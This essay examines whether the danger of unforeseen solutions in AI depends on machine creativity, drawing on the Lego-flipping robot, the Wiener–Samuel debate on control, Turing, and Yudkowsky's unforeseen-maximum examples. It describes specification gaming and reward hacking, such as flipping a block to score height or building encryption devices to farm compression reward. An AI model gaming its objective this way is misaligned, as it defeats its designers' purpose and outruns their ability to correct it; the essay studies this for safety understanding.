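# Why the danger of unforeseen solutions does not depend on machines being creative

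## Creativity, search and unforeseen solutions

In artificial intelligence, an unforeseen solution is a high-scoring way of meeting a stated objective that the people who set the objective had not considered. Some unforeseen solutions are welcome discoveries, but others satisfy the wording of the objective and defeat its purpose. AI safety researchers worry that a capable system could do serious harm this way. One response, called the deflationary view here, is that AI systems are not creative, and that what looks like creativity is only search for whatever scores best against an objective. The question is whether the deflationary view, if true, removes the danger.

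### How search works

Search has three parts. A generator produces candidate solutions, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and a selection step keeps or refines those with the best scores. Usually the generator then starts another round from the selected candidates, and this repeats until a candidate scores well enough or time runs out.

Evolutionary algorithms show the pattern most plainly. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe the usual procedure. The program copies a data structure that serves as a digital genome, makes random changes to the copies, and ranks the results by a fitness function, which is a metric that expresses the researcher's goal. To evolve a walking robot, for instance, a researcher might measure how far each controller takes the robot before it falls, and breed from those that got farthest. (Some work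 in the field does without a fitness function and lets digital organisms compete for memory or processor time. That is selection without a stated objective, and it falls outside the definition of search above.)

In reinforcement learning the candidates are ways of behaving. A program called the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that takes it from states to actions is its policy. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, r_t for the reward at step t and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, then training looks for the θ that maximises

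J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) r_t ],

the expected sum of discounted rewards. The generator is the current policy plus some random noise, which leads the agent to try actions it would not otherwise take. Selection is gradual here. No single attempt survives, but the algorithm keeps adjusting θ so that the policy moves towards actions with higher estimated returns.

A language model fits the pattern less obviously. It produces text one fragment at a time, drawing each from probabilities based on the fragments before it. Producing a single answer this way is hardly a search. The process becomes a search when somebody generates a hundred answers to the same programming problem, runs each against a set of tests and keeps the one that passes the most. The model is then the generator and the tests are the scoring rule.

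How far such a search gets depends heavily on its generator. Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, illustrate this with the density of good candidates, d = |G|/|B|, where B is the set of all possible candidates and G the set of good ones. Of the 17,576 three-letter strings, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, so d is about 0.076 and the chance that fifty random draws all miss is less than 2%. For 410-page books, Ventura and Brown put the density at roughly 10^−655,980, even if any string of valid English words counts as a good book. Blind guessing finds nothing in a space like that, so a search needs some way of steering toward good candidates to succeed there.

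### The Lego-stacking robot

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into the same difficulty on a small scale. They wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 simulated seconds. The obvious reward is one point for stacked bricks and nothing otherwise. When both bricks started on the table, the agent learned nothing, because its random movements almost never produced a stack to reward. So the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the agent receives 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for raising that brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking.

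Popov and colleagues needed several attempts to get these rewards right. One version produced a grip that was no use for stacking. Under another, the agent never stacked the bricks, because doing so would have cut off the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In another case the agent simply flipped the brick over, because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller description of this case. The task was to put a red block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block, so the agent could earn it by turning the block upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

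In the Lego example, the intended outcome was a red block sitting on a blue one. The proxy, the measure that training actually optimised, was the height of one face of the red block. The specification is broader than the proxy and includes everything that defines success for a system: rewards, tests, instructions and, in Krakovna and colleagues' usage, the training environment. Here, it included the simulator's physics and the bricks' starting positions. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the measure is a reward or a test score.

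The proxy was reasonable. In nearly every situation a person would picture, a brick whose underside is well above the table has been picked up. Popov and colleagues made a similar assumption in their table of rewards, where they remark that the required height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The mistake was not hard to repair once someone had seen it, and the finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

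### What counts as creative

Whether the flip was creative depends on the definition. Many researchers use what they call the standard definition, which the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger discussed in 2012. It defines creativity as the production of something both original and effective, however it is produced. Lehman and colleagues adopt this definition for evolutionary algorithms to avoid philosophical disputes about the word. Hertzmann (2023), in *What is Creativity?*, observes that if useful new output is all that matters, then computers have been creative for decades. Other accounts require more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the open questions whether a creative process must be conscious or must express the creator's agency.

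Some psychologists want a further criterion, surprise. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, combines all three in a formula for how creative an idea is to the person who has it:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v).

Here p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is its usefulness, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Each runs from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 is original, very useful and partly an informed hunch, but it scores only about 0.41. Because the formula multiplies its terms, an idea is not creative at all if it was certain to come to mind straight away, if it is useless, or if its usefulness was already fully known.

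Under both the standard definition and Simonton's formula, whether flipping the Lego block was creative depends on who is judging. The flip was highly effective as measured by the proxy but worthless for the intended outcome. Simonton complains that researchers are often unclear about whose assessment of originality and effectiveness they mean.

In Simonton's formula for creativity, the surprise that counts is that of whoever has the idea, but a solution is unforeseen when the designers did not expect it. Lehman and colleagues likewise define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They add that people can fail to foresee what their own program will do because, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. A machine can therefore produce an unforeseen solution without imagination.

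### Two deflationary views

People who say that machines "only search" may mean either of two quite different things.

They may mean that machine search falls short of creativity. Paul and Stokes give a philosophical basis for this in *Attributing Creativity*, where they argue that a thing is creative only if the right kind of process produced it. Ventura and Brown reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They argue that good artefacts are too rare for creativity to be a direct search among artefacts, and that it is better understood as a search for short programs that take a long time to run and produce valuable things. They also think language modelling probably won't lead to creativity, because training teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its data.

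The density argument is sound against blind search over a large space, and the robot that learned nothing from the bare stacking reward is a fair example. The argument about language models is weaker. It rests partly on defining training data as not creative, and it addresses what a model tends to produce when sampled, but not what a scoring rule might select from a very large number of samples, including improbable ones.

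The other possible meaning is that all creativity, including human creativity, is search. The classic source is the work of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built some of the earliest AI programs. *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell and Simon, 1959), a RAND Corporation report on which Shaw also worked, treated creative thinking as a kind of problem solving, and so as something a program could do. In a memoir of Newell for the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Simon traced the idea to the mathematician George Polya, whose teaching had persuaded Newell that heuristic, "the art of guided search", played a key part in creative thought. An AI researcher quoted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) said that humans also create by means of a program, which biology supplies and experience modifies.

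The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related position in 1960 with his theory of blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces "thought trials" without knowing which will work, and keeps the ones that do. These trials can be blind without being random, as when someone tries every combination of a lock in numerical order. Simonton, the theory's main advocate among psychologists, concedes that he once confused blindness with randomness. He now measures sightedness, the opposite of blindness, as the product of how likely an idea is to come to mind at once (p), how well it works (u), and how far the thinker already knew that it would work (v). A perfectly sighted idea has the maximum value on all three, so there is nothing left to look for.

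Campbell and Simon disagreed about where new ideas come from. The Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, narrowed its search by keeping any step that made a formula more similar to the one it was meant to prove. A blog post, *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), reproduces Campbell's comments on this rule. He held that such selectivity is "already achieved wisdom" and cannot explain an innovative solution, which has to come from blindly generating alternatives within the space the rule leaves open. He also noted that the rule excludes roundabout solutions in which similarity must first decrease.

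Campbell's theory remains contested. He claimed that blind variation and selective retention lies behind "all genuine increases in knowledge". The book *Without Miracles*, which quotes this claim, concedes that some statements of the theory may be true by definition. Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg object that creative people do not work blindly, because they have a fair idea of where they are going. This objection is less damaging to the broader claim that creativity is search, since people with a fair idea of where they are going still generate ideas that have to pass some test.

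If machine search falls short of creativity, then machines lack something that human inventors have, and one might hope that they would need it to be dangerous. If all creativity is search, there is no basis for that hope, because machines and human inventors are doing the same kind of thing, and people have found harmful ways of reaching their goals.

### When an unforeseen solution is dangerous

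An unforeseen solution need not be bad. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal in that game. Both solutions were novel ways to get a high score, but in Go a high score means winning, which is what the designers wanted.

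A solution of this kind becomes dangerous when four conditions hold together:

1. It scores well on the stated objective, so that selection favours it.
2. The designers did not anticipate it, so that they have put nothing in place to exclude it.
3. It harms something the designers care about.
4. The system can carry it out before anyone intervenes.

The flipped block meets the first two conditions but not the others. It used up some training time in a simulator, and the researchers could examine what had happened and change the reward at leisure. Move 37 does not meet the third condition, because it harmed nothing. Whether a solution meets the last two conditions depends on where the system acts and what it can affect, as well as on how it searches. A robot arm among simulated bricks can do very little damage whatever its reward function, but a system that controls real machinery or has access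 to other people's computers may be able to do much more.

None of the four conditions mentions creativity, which suggests that the danger of unforeseen solutions exists whether or not the search that finds them is creative. Defenders of the deflationary view can reply that if machines only search, the fault lies in the specification and is therefore easier to fix. The Lego case seems to favour this reply, since Krakovna and colleagues trace the flip to a badly specified task and find no flaw in the learning algorithm.

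## The view that a machine which originates nothing poses no danger of its own

The view that machines originate nothing is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace was describing what the engine could do, and her remark bears on safety only if one adds a further premise.

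Many people have held that a machine which originates nothing poses no danger of its own. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, set out their reasoning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). They assume that machines cannot be original, or, as they often put it, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. They infer that a machine made by humans must stay under human control, because people can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like, and so they dismiss the danger. Wiener thought this whole attitude mistaken. Four months later, an IBM engineer defended it in the same journal, *Science*.

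### Samuel's case

The engineer was Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play checkers well enough to beat him, so he knew what a learning machine could do. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of his reply to Wiener, dated 16 September 1960. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the next clause: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel made an exception only for occasional malfunctions.

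Samuel also argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer also supplied. On this account, a checkers program that appears to want to trap a piece is only working out the consequences of its author's wish to win games. A machine, he held, can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

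Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He nonetheless expected learning machines to be common within a few years, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for Fortune magazine. He also expected programs that modify their own rules, program other machines and design more powerful ones. But he thought people would have to show a machine how to do each of these things, which would require them to understand more than they already did. Samuel said that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than duplicating the intelligence it is to simulate. In Burck's paraphrase, man is "the great originator" and so "will necessarily be on top".

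Samuel acknowledged one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building a reasonable facsimile was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

This view combines two claims. The first is that everything a machine does comes from its program and its data. The second is that human understanding, and with it human control, will keep ahead of what machines can do. The first claim does not show that machines are safe unless the second is also true.

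Samuel's closing dilemma shows why a machine that originates nothing can still be dangerous. Some of his colleagues readily accepted that people are mechanical. According to Burck, Newell and Simon held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Human beings can be very dangerous even though, if Newell and Simon were right, they produce only what heredity and experience put into them.

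### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Alan Turing had answered Lovelace's remark ten years before Samuel's article. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew and had not shown what machines could never do. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other digital machine. If any digital machine could originate something, then so could the engine.

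Turing then considered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked in reply who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching, or from well-known general principles. The second, which he thought better, was that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He contradicted this from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

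Turing explained that machines surprised him because he worked out what to expect in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage at one point ought to be the same as at another, then forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. He expected critics to object that the surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book.

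Turing suspected that the belief that machines cannot surprise us came from a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that as soon as a mind learns a fact, it also knows all the consequences of that fact. He wrote that this assumption is useful in many circumstances, but false.

Turing's point shows that Samuel's phrase "put in" is ambiguous. It can mean that the program and data determine a result, or that the programmer also knows the result will follow. Samuel was right about causation, but safety depends on what the programmer knows, because people can guard only against results they expect. Assuming that the programmer knows whatever the program determines is the fallacy Turing described. For some programs, even a careful programmer cannot know the result without running them.

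Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, but it does not cover the mistakes of a machine that is working properly. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine produces something false. He pointed out that a program that generalises from examples must be expected to go wrong occasionally even when nothing in it has broken.

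People who did not write a program are even less able to predict what it will do. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to an untried number. Everything the program produced came from what Turing had put into it, but it was still opaque to anyone who could see only its behaviour.

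### Origination and surprise

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix calls it "peculiar" that Turing translated a claim about originating things into a claim about surprising people. She thinks that originating something means interpreting shared social and cultural expectations and challenging them while remaining intelligible. In her view, this requires creative autonomy, the ability to question and change given rules. She sees only operational autonomy in a pupil who has mastered long division or a computer that plays Go.

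Delacroix's main example is AlphaGo's move 37, one of the many moves that the rules of Go allowed. It mattered because it upset strategic assumptions that experts widely shared. AlphaGo found it in a search space of roughly 10^170 possibilities, without having to interpret anything beyond the game. She concludes that Lovelace's insight still held for the learning machines of 2021, because they arguably lacked the necessary powers of interpretation.

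She is right that origination and surprise are different. Origination is a property of the machine or of the process inside it. Surprise depends on what an observer expected, so the same event can surprise some people and not others. Delacroix notes that move 37 itself did not surprise the general public. If anything surprised them, it was that a machine could surprise the experts.

Turing's version of the question is the useful one for understanding the danger of unforeseen solutions. Of the four conditions that make such a solution dangerous, only the designers' failure to anticipate it involves novelty, and that condition describes the designers rather than the machine. All four can therefore hold even if Lovelace was right that the machine originates nothing.

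Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, such as Turing's with his voltages, from deeper ones that make people reconsider their understanding of the world. This distinction matters a great deal to the question of originality, but it is a poor guide to harm. An engineer who misjudges a voltage learns nothing profound but may still start a serious fire. The upturned Lego brick was also a trivial surprise, since it came from measuring height at the wrong point.

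Delacroix also does not find it reassuring that machines originate nothing. She worries that systems that inform college admissions, parole decisions and health care may weaken people's drive to question the norms behind those practices. One can thus accept Lovelace's premise, as some philosophers today do, without accepting Samuel's conclusion. This report has no clear example of anyone in 2025 or 2026 inferring low risk from machines' lack of originality, so Samuel's argument should not be attributed to current researchers.

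Even in Samuel's day, the premise that machines originate nothing could be a reason for concern. The psychologist Ulric Neisser was uneasy about computers because they did not think as people do. If they did, he told Burck, "there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men". People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer, Neisser said, can be relied on only in situations its programmer anticipated. He thought this limitation harmless in technical work with simple criteria of success, but extremely important in social, military and government decisions.

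### Wiener's argument from originality

Wiener's article conflates two arguments. One is that learning machines are original. The other, the control argument, is that people may be unable to correct a machine in time when they have given it the wrong purpose.

The evidence for originality came from checkers, and so from the kind of program that Samuel had written. Wiener first described a machine that does not learn. It scores each legal move on several factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. In the simplest case the total is a weighted sum,

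V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f is the value of a factor and each w is the weight attached to it. A learning machine also stops from time to time to examine the record of past games. It works out which weights would have corresponded best to won games, and then plays on with those.

Suppose a move wins one piece but loses two units of mobility. With weights of 3 for pieces and 1 for mobility, it scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the machine chooses it over a quiet move that scores 0. If experience lowers the weight for pieces to 1, the same move scores −1 and the machine plays the quiet move instead. An opponent who had been winning by offering it pieces could no longer win that way.

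Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines could play markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He conceded that the list of factors was rigid, and that the machines were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. Even so, he thought they "unquestionably" showed originality, both in their tactics and in the detailed weighting of their strategy. He also said they escaped the completely effective control of their makers.

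Wiener and Samuel need not disagree about the facts. The programmer chose the factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, and the games then determined the weights. Wiener called the result original because nobody had chosen those weights. Samuel considered them a subsidiary product of rules he had written. Burck reports Samuel's view that the machine beat him by making "a detailed but unimaginative analysis" with a perfect memory and great speed, and that it used no technique unknowable to man.

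Samuel has a good case on originality, since adjusting numbers in a formula that somebody else wrote is a modest achievement by Delacroix's standards. But Samuel's explanation weakens his claim about control. He said that the machine's analysis took a few seconds and would have taken a person years. If so, a person could not have checked it before the machine moved.

### Wiener's argument about control

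The control argument starts from this difference in speed. Wiener wrote that machines often outdo people at tasks even when they "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". People can in principle criticise what a machine does, but their criticism comes too late if they understand its operation only after it has finished. He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before he can react and stop the car.

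Being able to stop a machine protects people only if they know when to stop it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient gets no information from them about the body's position and so cannot stand up. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but learn too late that they needed to press it.

Wiener named a mistaken purpose as another source of danger, besides slowness and ignorance. His clearest example is a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

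Wiener's military example is more serious. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the launching of weapons in a push-button war. Designers could not train them on real wars, because fighting enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The designers would have to use a war game, in which the machine learns to win according to rules and points. Like the height of the Lego brick, the points are a proxy. If the rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

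Wiener also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man asks a wish-granting talisman for £200. The wish comes true literally when an official from the factory where his son works tells him that machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener's general principle was that when two agencies foreign to each other try to achieve a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, the results will be unsatisfactory. He wrote that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

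None of this requires originality. Even if Samuel was right about everything, and the bottle factory has no will and works no magic, the trouble comes from the instructions its owner gave it. Its apparent intention, to make as many bottles as possible, is the owner's intention "as specified in advance". A harmful route to the goal could arise through what Samuel called subsidiary intentions. The war machine uses rules its programmers supplied to derive a ruinous policy from the goal of scoring points, although the programmers wanted no such policy.

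Other parts of Wiener's article are more vulnerable to Samuel's objection that machines have no will. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and warned that machine dominance, which the writer Samuel Butler had predicted, was coming nearer. That comparison suggests that machines have goals of their own. Wiener also used a tale from the *Arabian Nights* to illustrate literal-minded magic. In it, a fisherman frees a genie and learns that it has vowed to destroy him, but that genie is hostile, not literal-minded.

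The bottle factory example is not entirely convincing, because an owner who looked into the warehouse during those six months would notice the bottles. Wiener's conclusion requires both a mistaken purpose and an inability to intervene, and the factory example meets the second condition only if the owner is inattentive. The war machine is a better example because nobody can undo a weapon's strike.

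Wiener's examples are thought experiments and stories, and he cited no machine that had done such harm. Burck made a similar complaint about other warnings of the period, which he said came from "supposition and extrapolation" and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. The complaint is partly fair, since Wiener's examples show that the harm is possible without originality but not how often it would happen.

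### What Samuel conceded later

Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, when he reviewed an older, more hopeful paper by Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified.

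Two decades without disaster are evidence against predictions of an early one, but weaker evidence against an argument about machines that people cannot correct in time, because few such machines had been in use. Samuel himself remarked that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was "still not fully realized".

In the older paper, from 1952, Wiener held that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted this sentence with approval. Wiener's reason was that the machine was inferior to the brain in organisation and complexity. In a version of the review dated one day later, Samuel (1981) acknowledged that the gap had narrowed but added that "the conclusion is still valid". He also wrote that Wiener's followers did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer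 for man's failings".

By this point Wiener and Samuel were close to agreeing about where the fault lies. In a 1949 draft quoted by Pessimists Archive, Wiener had predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel denied that the machine poses a danger of its own, but he did not deny that human stupidity can do harm through a machine, and that harm is no smaller when the fault is the programmer's.

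They still disagreed about control. Wiener held that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance to ward off disaster, and he feared that it would not. He wrote that automatic programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel also thought that control depended on understanding, but he thought understanding was bound to keep up because nobody can instruct a machine without it. His own checkers program is evidence against this, because he was able to build it by understanding how it learned, without understanding checkers as well as it played. Turing had already allowed for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental".

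## The argument that search alone is enough

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether people's understanding would keep up with their machines. If it does not, one can argue, without taking a side on whether machines are original, that harm may follow. The independence claim is that the danger of unforeseen solutions exists whether or not the search that finds them is creative. The argument for it has five premises.

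1. The system chooses among candidate solutions by their score on a proxy.
2. It can reach candidates that its designers did not consider.
3. The highest-scoring candidates within its reach are among those the designers did not consider, and they are harmful by the designers' own standards.
4. The search runs long enough to come across one of them.
5. The system can act on what it has found before anyone stops it.

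If all five premises are true, the system will do harm in a way that nobody anticipated. Premise 1 only restates the deflationary view, so anyone who holds that view already accepts it. Whether premise 5 is true depends on where people use the system.

The argument may still depend on creativity, even though none of its premises is about creativity. A defender of the deflationary view could reply that only a creative search would reach the harmful candidates, which would make premise 4 false of any machine that merely searches. Premise 4 therefore needs the closest look, after premises 2 and 3.

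### Unforeseen maxima

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, calls the situation in premises 2 and 3 an unforeseen maximum. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article in an online encyclopaedia for which he wrote much of the material on AI, gives a semi-formal definition. In slightly different notation, let U be the proxy and V the designers' true standard of what is good. The designers think about a set X of options, while the system searches a larger set Y that contains X. Let x* be the option in X with the highest expected U, and y* the option in Y with the highest expected U. The designers see that x* is also good by V. They conclude that a system built to maximise U will do x*, and they build it. The maximum is unforeseen, and bad, if

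y* ∉ X, E[U | y*] > E[U | x*], and E[V | y*] is far below E[V | x*].

The designers may have judged every option in X correctly, on both U and V. Their mistake was to assume that the best option in X is also the best in Y. Adding options can never lower the highest attainable U, but it can lower the V of the chosen option, because the system does not select for V.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, because nobody can think through more than a tiny part of a search space as large as AlphaGo's. Premise 3 is true of some tasks and false of others. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. If the designers want only a valid proof of a given statement, any candidate that passes the check will satisfy them. Tests of a computer program, however, cover a limited number of inputs, and a wrong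 program may happen to get all of those right.

Yudkowsky's best-known example responds to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. If the proxy counts smiles regardless of size, a given amount of matter yields the most smiles when they are very small.

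He gave a short version in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). At first the system makes living people smile, and the method seems to work. Then it becomes capable of molecular engineering. "We get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted," he wrote. The argument does not depend on this speculative technology, and Arbital also mentions regular doses of heroin as a way to produce smiles. The better-scoring option was out of reach during development, so watching the system at that stage could not have revealed it.

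Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, quotes Hibbard's objection that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions better than we do. Such a system would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered that people judge how stupid an action is by how far it is from their own goals. The result looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers had in mind, which is not part of the code. Training would not correct this either, because a young system cannot make molecular faces and so never receives one labelled "not a smile".

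Hibbard has a point, because the example assumes that the trained recogniser would give molecular faces a high score, and a better recogniser might not. By 2004 he had also proposed that the recogniser should keep learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it recognised. But his objection depends on the machine being good at judging what people would count as a smile. Someone who says that machines merely search for high scores, with no grasp of what anyone meant, can't easily use that objection.

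### The exchange about compression

A second example is an objective that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, designed to produce creativity. He has long argued that curiosity, art and science all come from one drive. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. Whenever it finds a way to store the same data in fewer bits, it receives a reward in proportion to the bits saved. The agent soon gets no reward from a dark room, whose record is already as short as it can be, and none from a screen of white noise, which cannot be compressed. Reward comes only from regularities the agent has not yet learned. Schmidhuber's example of a large saving is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that compresses a great many observations of falling apples.

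He presented the theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live, summarised him as saying that science and art are both about discovering how to compress more. According to Arbital, he also proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI.

Arbital reports that in the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested a different way to maximise this objective. The AI could build devices that encrypt very regular streams of data and later reveal the key. Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like noise, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the stored output with the key, a description of the cipher and a note that the message was a million zeros, which might take a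 few thousand bits. This saves more than 900,000 bits, and the agent can then start on the next device. The device has to choose the key at random and keep it hidden at first, because an agent that knew the key could compress the stream from the start and would gain nothing.

In the notation above, x* is doing art and science and y* is building these devices. Schmidhuber's point about white noise does not exclude them. He expected an agent to lose interest only in data that seems likely to remain incompressible, and here the agent knows that a key is coming. The devices are also not creative. The hundredth would earn as much reward as the first, but Simonton's formula would give it a creativity score close to zero, because the agent would think of the idea at once and already know that it worked.

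The New Atlantis's reporter made a different objection, that much creativity adds things, whereas compression removes them. But even if Schmidhuber was entirely right about art, the devices could still score higher than art.

Arbital is the source for this exchange, and it does not include Schmidhuber's reply. Schmidhuber's proposal in his paper is also more modest than the one Arbital attributes to him. He wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommended curiosity as a help when external rewards are rare. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against an AI whose only purpose is compression.

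### How likely a blind search is to find a loophole

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a loophole, meaning that it outscores every intended solution and defeats the designers' purpose. A program draws candidates at random, each independently of the others, and returns the one with the highest score. If p is the chance that a single draw is a loophole, the chance of finding at least one in N draws is

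P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose also that one candidate in ten is an intended solution. The chances are then as follows.

| Draws | At least one intended solution | At least one loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Because a loophole outscores everything else, the last column also gives the chance that the program returns one. At 100 draws the program looks excellent, because it nearly always finds an intended solution and a developer would have to run the search about a hundred times to expect one loophole. At 100,000 draws, with the same generator and scoring rule, it returns a loophole almost every time. The chance passes one half at about 6,900 draws.

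The formula contains only p and N, and neither measures creativity. A creative generator might well have a different p, but with any p above zero, a long enough search will probably reach a harmful candidate. At least in principle, this answers the objection that only a creative search could reach the harmful candidates.

A search with a poor generator can solve surprisingly many problems, but "long enough" to find a particular solution may be far too long in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of language models. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one try each, but with 10,000 tries it produced at least one correct answer for 57% of them. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem, even with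 10,000 tries.

### What the independence assumption hides

The table assumes that p is the same for every task. In reality p varies between tasks, and for a given average p this usually makes repeated sampling less likely to succeed. Suppose that half of all tasks have a loophole that turns up once in 5,000 draws, and that the other half have none. The average is still one in 10,000, but the chance of finding a loophole after 10,000 draws is 43%, compared with 63% in the table, and more draws can never raise it above 50%.

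*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this effect for correct answers. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems on an average of 27% of tries. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems.

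Testers can also miss a danger when a few cases are much more dangerous than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider a language model that receives n different queries, where query i has probability p_i of producing a harmful output. The chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), and a few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for most of it. Suppose that, out of a million queries, one has a 50% chance of producing harm and the rest have none. The risk over the million is 50%, but a test on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, has a one in a thousand chance of including the dangerous query. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions.

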